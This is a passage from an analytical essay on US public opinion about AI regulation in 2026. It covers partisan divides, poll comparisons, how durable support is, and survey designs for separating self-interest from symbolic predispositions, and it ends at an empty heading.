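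Campaign money hasn't clearly tied support for or opposition to AI regulation to either party. Leading the Future, a campaign group that AI investors launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, said it would back candidates from both parties. The use of AI in campaign advertisements was more one-sided. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that spending to promote AI-generated advertisements in the midterm elections had reached $187 million, and that about 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. Democrats who saw these advertisements might come to think of AI as a Republican tool, even though making advertisements with AI is not a position on regulating it.

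Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported three days after the accord that industry leaders had been warmly welcomed at the White House but were bracing for a Democratic Congress. If AI companies come to depend on Republicans for protection from Democratic bills, voters will find it much easier to see where each party stands on AI regulation.

### Gaps in level and gaps in direction

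Majorities of both parties can support a rule even when a poll shows a large gap between them. If 86% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favour it, the parties differ by 25 points, but only in their level of support. A split of 60% to 40% is a smaller gap, but the parties now differ in direction. A gap in direction matters more to a politician, because working with the other party would mean opposing most of her own voters.

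Both kinds of gap appear in *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety is the higher priority in AI | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Innovation is the higher priority | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Trump puts innovation first | 63% | 60% | 42% |
| Trump puts safety first | 3% | 9% | 28% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 15% | 40% |
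| Disapprove of it | 86% | 50% | 18% |
| Not sure about it | 10% | 36% | 42% |

Democrats and Republicans differ by only 7 points on what matters most in AI and lean the same way, but they lean in opposite directions on Trump's record. A question about regulation that named the president would therefore probably reveal a much larger partisan divide than one that didn't.

Many Republicans hadn't settled on a view of Trump's AI policy. While 77% approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. At least 15% of Republicans must also have held a different priority from the one they believed he held, since 73% put safety first and 42% thought he put innovation first (73 + 42 − 100 = 15). In Zaller's terms, these people had received the cue but not accepted it, at least not yet.

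Survey questions about intensity can make groups seem to hold opposing views when they differ only in degree. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The 29% excludes any Republicans who thought the risks were fairly serious, even though they would agree with most Democrats that the risks are serious.

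Trump's firmest supporters are closer to his position on data centres than other Republicans are. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that Republicans opposed having one in their own community by 52% to 18%. The strongest supporters of his MAGA movement were also opposed, but by a smaller margin of 42% to 25%. If those supporters also pay the most attention to what he says, this is how a division would begin under Zaller's model. They may instead have favoured industrial building all along.

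### Views of the companies and the parties

Partisan differences have grown faster in opinions of AI companies than in opinions of AI rules. In the Axios Harris ratings of 100 well-known companies' reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also scored higher among Republicans. The change followed the election of a president who favours the industry, so party cues are a plausible explanation, though OpenAI also became more openly commercial in the same period.

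Anthropic's ratings are harder to explain that way. Earlier in 2026, Trump and his defence secretary had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products after it refused to allow its technology to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Republicans who followed the president should have turned against Anthropic and Democrats should have warmed to it, but its partisan gap was only 1 point. Perhaps few people had heard of the dispute, or perhaps Republicans had previously liked the company more than Democrats did and the dispute closed the gap. The 2026 ratings can't show which is right because they were the first to include Anthropic.

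In a survey reported by The Washington Times, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans. The newspaper's conclusion that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies is stronger than its figures support.

Three September polls differed on which party voters trust on AI. The New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild reported had Republicans ahead 42% to 40%, within its margin of error. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (2026) found a "significant advantage" for Democrats. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead 42% to 29%.

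The New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls found similar shares for the Democrats, at 40% and 42%, but very different shares for the Republicans, at 42% and 29%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 13% volunteered that there was no difference between the parties and 16% gave no opinion, while only 18% in the Times/Siena poll chose neither party. Many people who lean Republican but are unhappy with the party's record on AI may name their own party when pressed and neither party when they can avoid choosing. If so, the Republican lead in the Times/Siena poll reflects party loyalty more than confidence in the party on AI.

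The 16% with no opinion is also unusually high, compared with 4% to 6% on the other six issues in Quinnipiac's poll, which ranged from health care to corruption. Voters seem to know which party they prefer on immigration, but neither party has an established reputation on AI. The averages also hide large differences between groups of voters. Rothschild reports that Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 points among those under 30.

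Which party people trust on "AI" doesn't show what they want that party to do. One voter might choose the Republicans to speed up development, while another might choose them out of fear of losing to China and still want safety tests. When Quinnipiac asked more directly about candidates, 71% of voters preferred those who support stricter guardrails.

### Testing candidates' positions

Toscano and Stone's survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, is the most detailed test of how a position on AI might affect support for a candidate. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. The institute had publicly opposed federal pre-emption several times. Toscano and Stone tried to word the questions neutrally and point out that some respondents complained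 of a bias *towards* AI. Those complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, because people who hate AI may see a bias towards it even in a question tilted slightly against it.

Each respondent read about a candidate in their own district with a randomly assigned party and position. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

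Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. The two groups differed on pre-emption and faster permits. Harris voters reacted badly to candidates who supported either, while Trump voters nationally were close to neutral on both.

Republicans' views of pre-emption depended on where they lived. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, voters of both parties reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who supported it. In the states where he did worst, Republican voters favoured such candidates. This may be because people consider whose laws Congress would override. A Republican in California might welcome a federal law that stopped the Democrats who run her state from regulating AI, while a Republican in Utah would lose rules written by politicians from her own party. She could object out of loyalty to her state's leaders, because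 she would lose the rules' protection, or for both reasons.

This state-by-state result warrants caution. Three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three groups of states make 36 combinations, averaging about 170 respondents each. A net score from 170 people has a margin of error of around 12 points, so small differences between combinations could easily be due to chance.

Toscano and Stone call their results "genuine causal estimates", and randomisation makes it fair to compare how people reacted to the different positions. But respondents were predicting their own behaviour. A Trump voter who says pre-emption would make her less likely to support a Republican may still vote for him in November, when the alternative is a Democrat she disagrees with on taxes, abortion and immigration.

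The experiment also measures how an AI policy changes people's opinion of a candidate, which is the reverse of a party cue, where a candidate's party changes people's opinion of the policy. To measure the cue, researchers would describe the same licensing law to everyone, tell a random third that Trump supports it and another third that Democratic leaders do, and then ask everyone whether it should pass. If Republican support rose by 15 points when people heard that Trump supported the law and fell by 15 when they heard that Democratic leaders did, party leaders could move opinion a long way in either direction.

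Another part of the survey comes close to half of such an experiment, because Toscano and Stone showed respondents statements by public figures without naming them. Hawley's attack on AI drew agreement from 44%, and 60% agreed with a call by Pope Leo XIV for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment". Respondents split almost evenly on the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. If a random half of the sample had also seen the names, comparing the two halves would have shown how many Democrats stop agreeing with Hawley once they know that he is a Republican.

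Some messengers may carry no party cue. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. State legislators of both parties were about equally willing to consult academics on the ethics or security of AI. But climate scientists were independent experts too, and their consensus did not stop the parties from dividing over climate change.

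### Before and after the White House accord

The accord of 29 September might have lowered Republicans' demand for new rules, if they concluded that Trump had dealt with the problem, or raised it, if they took his signature as permission to worry about AI.

The gap between the parties was smaller in polls taken after that date than in those taken before it, probably because the questions differed rather than because opinion changed. The gap was about 25 points in the YouGov and AP-NORC polls of September, whose questions were about the risks and pace of AI. It was 19 points in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 13 in the Navigator poll of early October, whose questions were about regulation.

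Annenberg's poll of February and March and the University of Southern California's October poll can be compared more closely, since both asked whether the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The share of Republicans who thought so was 15 points higher in the later poll, and the gap between the parties was 18 points, compared with 24 in the earlier one. The polls used different samples and wordings, and were separated by seven months of news about AI, so the accord may not have caused any of the change. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that the accord persuaded Republicans that the government had done enough.

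The Reuters/Ipsos poll, whose interviews began around the day after the signing, supports the same conclusion. Most voters thought that neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Dislike of data centres also lasted through the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed building them in their communities.

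Opinion may have stayed the same because many voters never heard of the accord, or because they learned little from it. Its commitments were voluntary, so Republican voters had no party position on compulsory rules to follow. They would have one if Trump vetoed a bill requiring safety tests.

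## How durable the support is

If Trump vetoed a bill requiring safety tests, some of its supporters might change their minds. Others might go on telling pollsters that they wanted the tests but stop caring, or care and do nothing about it. Durable support therefore involves four properties, and researchers measure each in a different way:

- stability, or whether the same person gives the same answer months later, which only a panel survey can show
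- resistance, or whether she still gives it after hearing a case against regulation, which a survey experiment can test
- salience, or how much the issue matters to her compared with other issues, which pollsters measure by asking people to rank or rate issues
- readiness to act or pay, which shows best in what people do, such as signing a petition, voting or accepting a higher price

A nurse might support strict rules on AI for years and remain unpersuaded by every argument against them, but still vote for a senator based on the price of petrol.

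### Steady percentages and changing answers

The political scientist Philip Converse showed in 1964 why a series of ordinary polls can't establish that people's opinions are stable. He used a survey that questioned the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% took the same side two years later, when 50% would have done so by chance. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and made up an answer to be polite, and he called these answers non-attitudes.

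Philip Converse's best evidence came from a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If people had real opinions that gradually changed, their answers should have matched their earlier ones less well after four years than after two, but they matched about equally well. A mixture of people with fixed opinions and people answering at random would produce that pattern.

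A national percentage can hold steady even when many people change their answers. Suppose that 40% of Americans always want more regulation of AI, 8% never do, and 52% answer at random. Half of the random group will say yes in any poll, so every poll will show 40 + 26, or 66%, the figure in Navigator's October survey. But between any two polls, 26% of Americans will have changed their answer.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that unstable survey answers were largely the result of vague questions. Someone with a settled view can answer a vague question differently on different days, and after Achen corrected for this kind of error, opinions looked much more stable. "More regulation of AI" is vague in this way. Panel surveys on the subject, such as Grant, Green and Evans's, are new, so most of the evidence on non-attitudes about AI is indirect.

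*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and early November 2024. Only 24% picked the right answer out of three on how language models work, fewer than would have by guessing. People can want a technology regulated without knowing how it works, so it is more worrying that 30% said they didn't know or gave an answer the researchers couldn't classify when asked to describe in their own words how automation and AI were affecting jobs. Yet 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and job losses were one of the main reasons they gave.

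Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, shows more signs of unsettled opinion. In March, 56% of Americans were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year, while 52% were concerned that one of them would lose a job for any reason in that time. Job loss for any reason includes job loss to AI, so the first figure shouldn't be higher. The word "AI" seems to have added some worry.

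The firm also asked about optimism in two ways. 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, but 44% were optimistic about its "future development". The share who were pessimistic hardly changed, at 39% and 41%. Pessimism therefore looks more stable than optimism, though without a panel we can't tell whether the same people were pessimistic both times.

A majority that includes many non-attitudes can last for years if nothing disturbs it. But a campaign can easily shift it, because the people answering at random have no opinion of their own that would lead them to resist.

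### What should make support rise or fall

If the symbolic explanation is right and support comes from stable predispositions, it should last whether or not AI takes many jobs. But it could disappear within weeks if leaders attached a new symbol to the issue, for instance by persuading the retired voter that billionaires had written the law. Such sudden shifts should happen only occasionally, and party signals are their most likely cause.

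Support that comes from material stakes should rise with layoffs and electricity bills, and fall if hiring recovers. Battiston and colleagues report that when Massimo Anelli's team showed workers what language models could do in their own occupations, it affected their support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. So people seem to revise their views of regulation when they see their own work at risk.

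Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who expects a real populist backlash once unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI for it. That would be roughly 3.4 million more Americans out of work. What people blame may matter more than how many lose their jobs, since workers who lost jobs to earlier machines sometimes blamed trade or immigrants. Hall also points out that Americans have disliked social media for ten years without doing much about it politically.

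If support for AI regulation comes from perceived danger, it should rise after incidents. Such an effect can fade quickly, as it did with gun policy. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of American voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important to their vote. Four months later, that share had fallen by 17 points, while the importance of other issues had not changed significantly.

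The shooting had receded by then, but Congress had also passed a gun law, and that could lower concern too. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which turns the heating off when the room is warm enough. His idea fits in one line:

demand for more = preferred level of policy − current level

Suppose a voter wants AI regulation at level 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the law stands at 2. She tells Navigator that she wants more. Congress then passes a licensing law that raises the level to 6, and she answers that the amount is about right. A poll would show one fewer person asking for more regulation, although her preferences haven't changed. If the law went to 8, she would ask for less. This thermostatic response also works in the other direction, so if Congress overrode state AI laws and put nothing in their place, demand for more regulation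 should rise.

Defence spending is the standard example. In 1980 more than half of respondents to the General Social Survey said the country spent too little on defence. By 1982, with Ronald Reagan's military build-up under way, fewer than a third said so.

The public's response depends on people noticing what the government has done, and few may notice a reporting requirement in a state law. If the share wanting "more regulation" fell after a major law, people might be satisfied with the law or opposed to it. Pollsters could find out which by asking whether people wanted to repeal it.

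### Arguments against regulation

Battiston and colleagues tested how easily political messages change demand for intervention. They randomly assigned respondents to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two. Respondents couldn't continue until they correctly answered questions about what they had read.

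| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Would sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant effect |

The figures are differences from the group that read nothing, in which 64% wanted intervention. The optimistic message would therefore lower support to about 61%, still a clear majority, and the pessimistic one would raise it to about 71%. The optimistic message's effect came entirely from people who had been pessimistic beforehand. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology, which suggests that AI had not yet become a partisan symbol in late 2024.

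Whichever statement they read, respondents gave similar estimates of their chance of losing their job to technology, so the change in demand looks more like sociotropic concern (concern for society as a whole) than self-interest.

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups was about 5 points. A 6.7-point effect would probably have shown up if it had fully lasted, but one that had shrunk to 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed. A real campaign would also repeat its message for months, while the experiment used one screen of text.

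The optimistic statement praised AI but did not mention the costs of regulating it. Gallego and Kuo tested the cost argument directly in *Preferences over AI Regulation*. Between April and August 2024, they surveyed large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States. They presented arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation, and ways to regulate AI without the government, and applied them to issues such as privacy, misinformation, security, discrimination and the replacement of workers.

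All three kinds of argument could change support in most of the countries. On most of the issues, naming the costs of regulation reduced support the most. Opponents of regulation might therefore persuade more people by describing its costs than by promoting AI's future benefits.

Support probably depends partly on who bears the cost. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and encouraging companies to innovate so that America stays ahead, even if that eliminated jobs. They chose helping workers by 58% to 20%. Neither question mentioned a cost to the respondent, such as another $10 a month for a bookkeeper's accounting software.

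### Signing, voting and paying

In Battiston and colleagues' survey, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed one. Almost 43% said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. At the end of the survey they could click through and sign, and about 3% of the sample did.

Inconvenience may explain part of the gap. The researchers wanted to show the link at the moment people said they would sign, but the polling company didn't allow it. Still, signing a petition one click away takes almost no effort, and someone who doesn't do it is unlikely to attend a hearing or spend a Saturday campaigning.

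The researchers conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilisation, because the optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share of people who said they would sign, mostly among those with no clear view of AI beforehand. This fits the idea of non-attitudes, because people without an opinion should be the easiest to put off. But the researchers couldn't match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read. They measured the effect on a promise that thirteen people in fourteen didn't keep, so the statements' effect on real mobilisation is unknown. The experiment does show that none of the statements made people more willing to sign, including the pessimistic one, which had raised demand for intervention the most.

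Even among the few people who signed a petition, the most popular choice was the balanced one, which called for protecting workers and promoting AI at the same time. Of the signers, 52% chose it, 36% chose the pessimistic petition and 12% chose the optimistic one.

People were much readier to act against data centres. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026. Ticking one more box takes seconds for someone already in the polling booth, and the decision affects a particular site. The places that held these votes were probably ones where opponents had organised. The results are strong evidence that people will vote against a data centre when one is on the ballot, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone would vote for a senator because she supports safety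 testing.

### Salience before and after the November elections

In early 2026, AI ranked 29th among the 39 issues that Blue Rose Research tracked, though its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* drew on the same firm's polling and described AI as a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Both descriptions can be true, because ten of the tracked issues ranked below AI.

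Whether salience then rose depends on how pollsters measured it. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked likely voters in competitive districts which single issue Congress should put first, while Navigator's national polls let people name several priorities. The AP-NORC survey reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) counted every issue that people considered among the most important for their vote. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes.

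| 2026 | Measure | AI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | Top priority for Congress, one choice | 1% | Navigator Research |
| September | Among several policy priorities | 16% | Boudreau |
| Early October | Among top five priorities | 21% | Navigator's October poll |
| 8–12 October | Among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | EconoTimes |
| November, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% | Mills |

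Navigator's national polls give the clearest sign of a rise. The September figure was more than double December's, which implies that AI went from less than 8% to 21% in about ten months. Nothing indicates that AI became many people's main reason for choosing a candidate. The two 1% figures come from different pollsters and questions, but with both so low, a large increase is unlikely.

Far more people prioritized other issues. In the AP-NORC survey, 85% counted the economy among their most important issues, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac had found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, so many people must have this concern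 but vote on something else.

Survey questions that allow only one answer can miss much of the public's concern about AI. A truck driver who fears software will take his job may well tell a pollster that his main issue is the economy. Blue Rose Research argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, though the firm sells economic messages and so has an incentive to think so. In Cygnal's survey, voters who had barely considered AI when choosing a candidate still placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries Democrats should crack down on.

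Data centres again ranked above AI in general as a voting issue. Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters rated data centre construction as extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8% liked such officials. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them.

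Low salience lets politicians ignore a majority. In April, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. A senator whose staff tell her AI is not among those issues can vote against safety testing to please a donor and expect to lose few votes, even if most of her constituents want the tests.

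### Nuclear power after accidents

Accidents can reduce public support for a technology whose risks most people can't judge for themselves, as happened with nuclear power. Polls that the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed in 1994 show that American support for building more nuclear plants fell after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, partly recovered, and then declined over the following years. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, added to the opposition.

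The Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011 had no such effect in the United States. Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy just before the disaster, and the same share did a year later. Support fell to 44% in 2016, when oil and gas were cheap and there had been no new accident, then rose to 61% by 2025. The price of other energy seems to have affected support more than fear did over those years.

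Europeans reacted differently to the Fukushima disaster. Three months after it, 94% of those voting in an Italian referendum rejected a return to nuclear power. The German government, which had recently extended the lives of its reactors, closed eight of them and set a date for closing the rest. Germany had had a strong anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, and Chernobyl's fallout had reached German farms and playgrounds. Fukushima revived feelings that many Germans already had and most Americans did not. The effect of an AI accident could likewise depend on what people already associate with AI companies.

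German support for phasing out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident did not last. When the last three reactors closed in April 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, 59% of Germans told the ARD-DeutschlandTrend poll that the closure was wrong. The government closed the reactors anyway, under a law parliament had passed within four months of the accident. An AI law passed soon after an accident could likewise stay in force long after most voters stopped supporting it.

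## Survey designs that can separate the two explanations

Researchers usually compare symbolic and material motives by putting a measure of each into one regression and seeing which has the larger coefficient. The comparison can go wrong even when both motives matter equally. Suppose that self-interest and ideology each have a true standardised effect of 0.30 on support for AI regulation and are uncorrelated with each other. The researchers measure ideology with a set of well-tried questions that have a combined reliability of 0.85. They measure self-interest with one question about whether AI threatens the respondent's job, which has a reliability of 0.40. Random error multiplies each coefficient by the square root of the reliability:

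self-interest: 0.30 × √0.40 ≈ 0.19

ideology: 0.30 × √0.85 ≈ 0.28

If self-interest and ideology each account for 9% of the variation in support (0.30²), but researchers measure ideology more accurately, they could estimate 3.6% for self-interest and 7.7% for ideology. They would then report that ideology matters about twice as much as self-interest, although the difference comes only from how well each was measured.

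Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, call a reliability of 0.40 fairly typical for a single question in psychology. Asking six questions of that quality raises the combined reliability to 6 × 0.40 / (1 + 5 × 0.40), or 0.80. The busing study had the same imbalance, with eight questions on racial intolerance but only one fact for each material stake.

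### Errors that controls do not remove

When the motives are correlated, measuring one poorly can also make the other look important when it isn't. Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate this with simulated data. On hot days people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools, so the two are correlated (.49 over 120 simulated days). Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of .33. A false link between ice cream and drowning appeared in 92% of 10,000 runs of the simulation.

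Larger samples make this mistake more likely, because even a small leftover correlation then becomes statistically significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 3,000 people and a reliability of 0.40, researchers would find a nonexistent effect 48% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Raising the reliability to 0.80 lowers the error rate to 16%.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose only self-interest affects support, with an effect of 0.30, and ideology correlates with self-interest at 0.30. With the reliabilities from the first example, self-interest would get a coefficient of about 0.18 and ideology about 0.05. In a survey of 3,000 people, the ideology coefficient would be statistically significant. Structural equation models can correct for random error if researchers ask several questions about each motive, but they can't correct for a question that measures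 the wrong thing.

Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats work in slightly more exposed occupations than Republicans. The difference is small enough that a large survey will include plenty of Republicans in exposed jobs, such as bookkeeping, and Democrats in less exposed ones, such as roofing. Controlling for party helps to compare them. However, one question about party doesn't capture how strongly people feel about it, so some of the effect of party loyalty can still end up in the coefficient for occupation.

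Asking people how much AI threatens them personally can exaggerate the role of self-interest, as it could with busing. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of early 2026, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours. In the Gallup data that Bloom and Makridis used, the parties differed by only one point on whether their jobs were likely to disappear. Some of the difference between the two surveys may come from their wording, since Annenberg asked about worry and included reduced hours, while Gallup asked about likelihood. But the most likely reason for so large a difference is that answers about worry also reflect how people feel about AI or about the president who promotes it.

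Controlling for a variable that the cause itself changed can hide the cause's effect, as it might in Caplan's proposed test of self-interest. Choosing whom to interview can also bias a comparison. People go to a public hearing on a data centre because they live near the site or because they feel strongly about technology companies. Those who live far away must mostly have come for the second reason. In a survey of the audience, the people with the least at stake would therefore look the most ideological, even if stakes and ideology were unrelated among all residents.

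### Stakes that arrive by chance

When stakes are assigned at random, people with and without one should otherwise be alike, so researchers need hardly any controls. The draft lottery assigned stakes this way, as did a recent American experiment in which non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that party loyalty, voting and opinions on policy did not significantly change. Recipients did become more favourable to their state's governor, and about two points warmer (on a scale from 0 to 100) towards their own and other racial groups. OpenResearch suggests that the money simply put them in a better mood.

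In ordinary surveys, people with higher incomes are more conservative on economic policy. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, which reports the experiment, found that the effect of the cash was statistically distinguishable from that pattern. A researcher relying on ordinary surveys would have expected the recipients to move to the right, but on the whole they didn't.

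This supports the view that political predispositions are hard to shift, but it is a poor test of self-interest because the money gave nobody a stake in a policy. No politician had provided it, and no law could take it away. OpenResearch suggests that economic shocks change people's politics when they can credit or blame the government. For example, a bookkeeper who loses her job to software could blame Congress if it had rejected a law that would have protected her job.

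AI will also give some people material stakes by accident. An employer with too few licences for a new AI tool might draw lots to decide which offices get it first. A company might shortlist three counties for a data centre and build in one, leaving the other two as a comparison group. That comparison is weaker than a lottery, since the company may have picked the county where it expected the least opposition. Sudden layoffs are more useful if researchers have interviewed people shortly beforehand. But layoffs also frighten people whose own jobs are safe, so researchers would need to compare workers at the firm with others in the same town who saw the same news.

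### Questioning the same people again

A panel survey removes the influence of anything about a person that doesn't change, such as her upbringing or the party her parents supported. If a translator loses half her commissions between March and September and starts to want AI regulated, her upbringing can't be the whole reason. A panel can also show what changed first. If people start to fear for their jobs and only later want regulation, the fear may be a cause. The opposite order would suggest that the fear is partly a justification for a view they already held.

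Panels are just as useful for studying parties. *Do voters follow?* (2021) surveyed a panel of Norwegians four times before, during and after their government's controversial 2014 proposal to ban street begging. A similar panel on AI would have to start before the parties took clear positions. If it started after a president had vetoed a safety bill, it couldn't show what his supporters thought before the veto.

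The translator may have lost her commissions between interviews, in the same months that her party's leaders began attacking AI companies. Comparing her with translators who kept their commissions would help separate the two effects.

Measurement error is also more damaging in a panel, because subtracting one answer from another removes much of the real difference between people and keeps the errors from both interviews. If a measure of perceived job risk has a reliability of 0.70 and people's answers in the two interviews correlate at 0.50, the reliability of the change is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. A panel study may therefore miss a real effect of rising job risk because it measured the rise poorly.

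### Telling people about their own jobs

Researchers can avoid waiting for real layoffs by telling a random half of workers what AI can do in their own occupations, as Anelli's team did. But a bookkeeper who receives this information may also conclude that AI is more powerful than she had thought, and want regulation because it now seems dangerous to everyone.

Giving a third group equally detailed information about someone else's occupation would help separate these reactions. Heinrich and Witko did something similar with news about two broad kinds of work. Suppose 60% of bookkeepers support a law when they read nothing, 64% when they read what AI can do in translation, and 70% when they read what it can do in bookkeeping. Then 4 points of the increase come from learning about AI's abilities in general, and the other 6 come from learning about their own work.

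The information can only affect people who didn't already know it. A programmer who has watched AI write code for a year learns nothing new from the experiment, so her answer won't change even if she wants regulation only because she fears for her job. Researchers should therefore ask about perceived risk before and after giving the information, and expect an effect on support only among respondents whose perceived risk has risen.

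### Bringing a group identity to mind

Researchers can't randomly assign symbolic predispositions, but they can randomly vary which ones people are thinking about. Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026), in *Us vs Them*, did this with 12,960 Americans in 2023 and 2024. Some respondents first chose which economic group people like them felt most threatened by, from a list that included tax-evading billionaires, big business, trade union activists and lazy people on welfare. Others chose from a cultural list that included evangelicals, supporters of White Pride and the LGBTQ community. Both sets of respondents described the people on each side before giving their views on ten economic and cultural issues. The control group first answered questions about threatening animals.

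After people thought about a conflict, the groups on either side of it were 8% to 35% further apart on various issues than in the control group, even though nobody had received new facts about those issues. For example, two groups that differed by 2 points on a ten-point scale would differ by 2.7 after a 35% increase. The results also held among independents, so the questions did more than remind people of their party.

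A retired voter who dislikes billionaires might answer questions about AI differently after seeing the economic list rather than the other one, but that would not be evidence of self-interest. Her dislike of billionaires is a symbolic predisposition, even though billionaires are an economic group, and thinking about them does not change what she stands to gain or lose.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), an experiment at Villanova University, applies a similar design to AI. According to the registration, Wang planned to recruit 600 to 800 people and first ask them what consequences they expected from AI. A random third would then reflect on their experiences as members of an economic group, another third would reflect on their experiences as members of a cultural group, and the rest would do neither. All of them would divide $100 in donations among four organisations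 and give their views on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. Data collection was due to end on 1 November 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

The Villanova study is probably too small to answer its most interesting question, which is whether the same reflection affects different groups differently. According to the registration, the smallest such difference the study could reliably detect is 0.49 to 0.56 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question with 60% support, 0.49 standard deviations is about 24 percentage points. The message about house prices moved Marble and Nall's liberal homeowners by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. A null result from Wang would therefore be weak evidence against effects of ordinary size. Also, none of the study's four policy areas is AI safety regulation.

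### Petitions and donations

Petitions and donations show whether people will act on their opinions, but not whether they do so out of loyalty or self-interest. Few of Battiston and colleagues' respondents acted on their opinions.

Dividing $100 among organisations, as in the Villanova study, costs the donor nothing if she can't keep any of it. It shows which cause she prefers, but not how much she would give up for it. Researchers could instead give each person $10 and let her keep it or donate some of it to a group that campaigns for mandatory testing. They could tell a random half that their party's leaders support the testing. If those people gave $4 on average and the others gave $3, the endorsement would have led people to give up an average of $1 more that they could have kept.

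### The price of an endorsement

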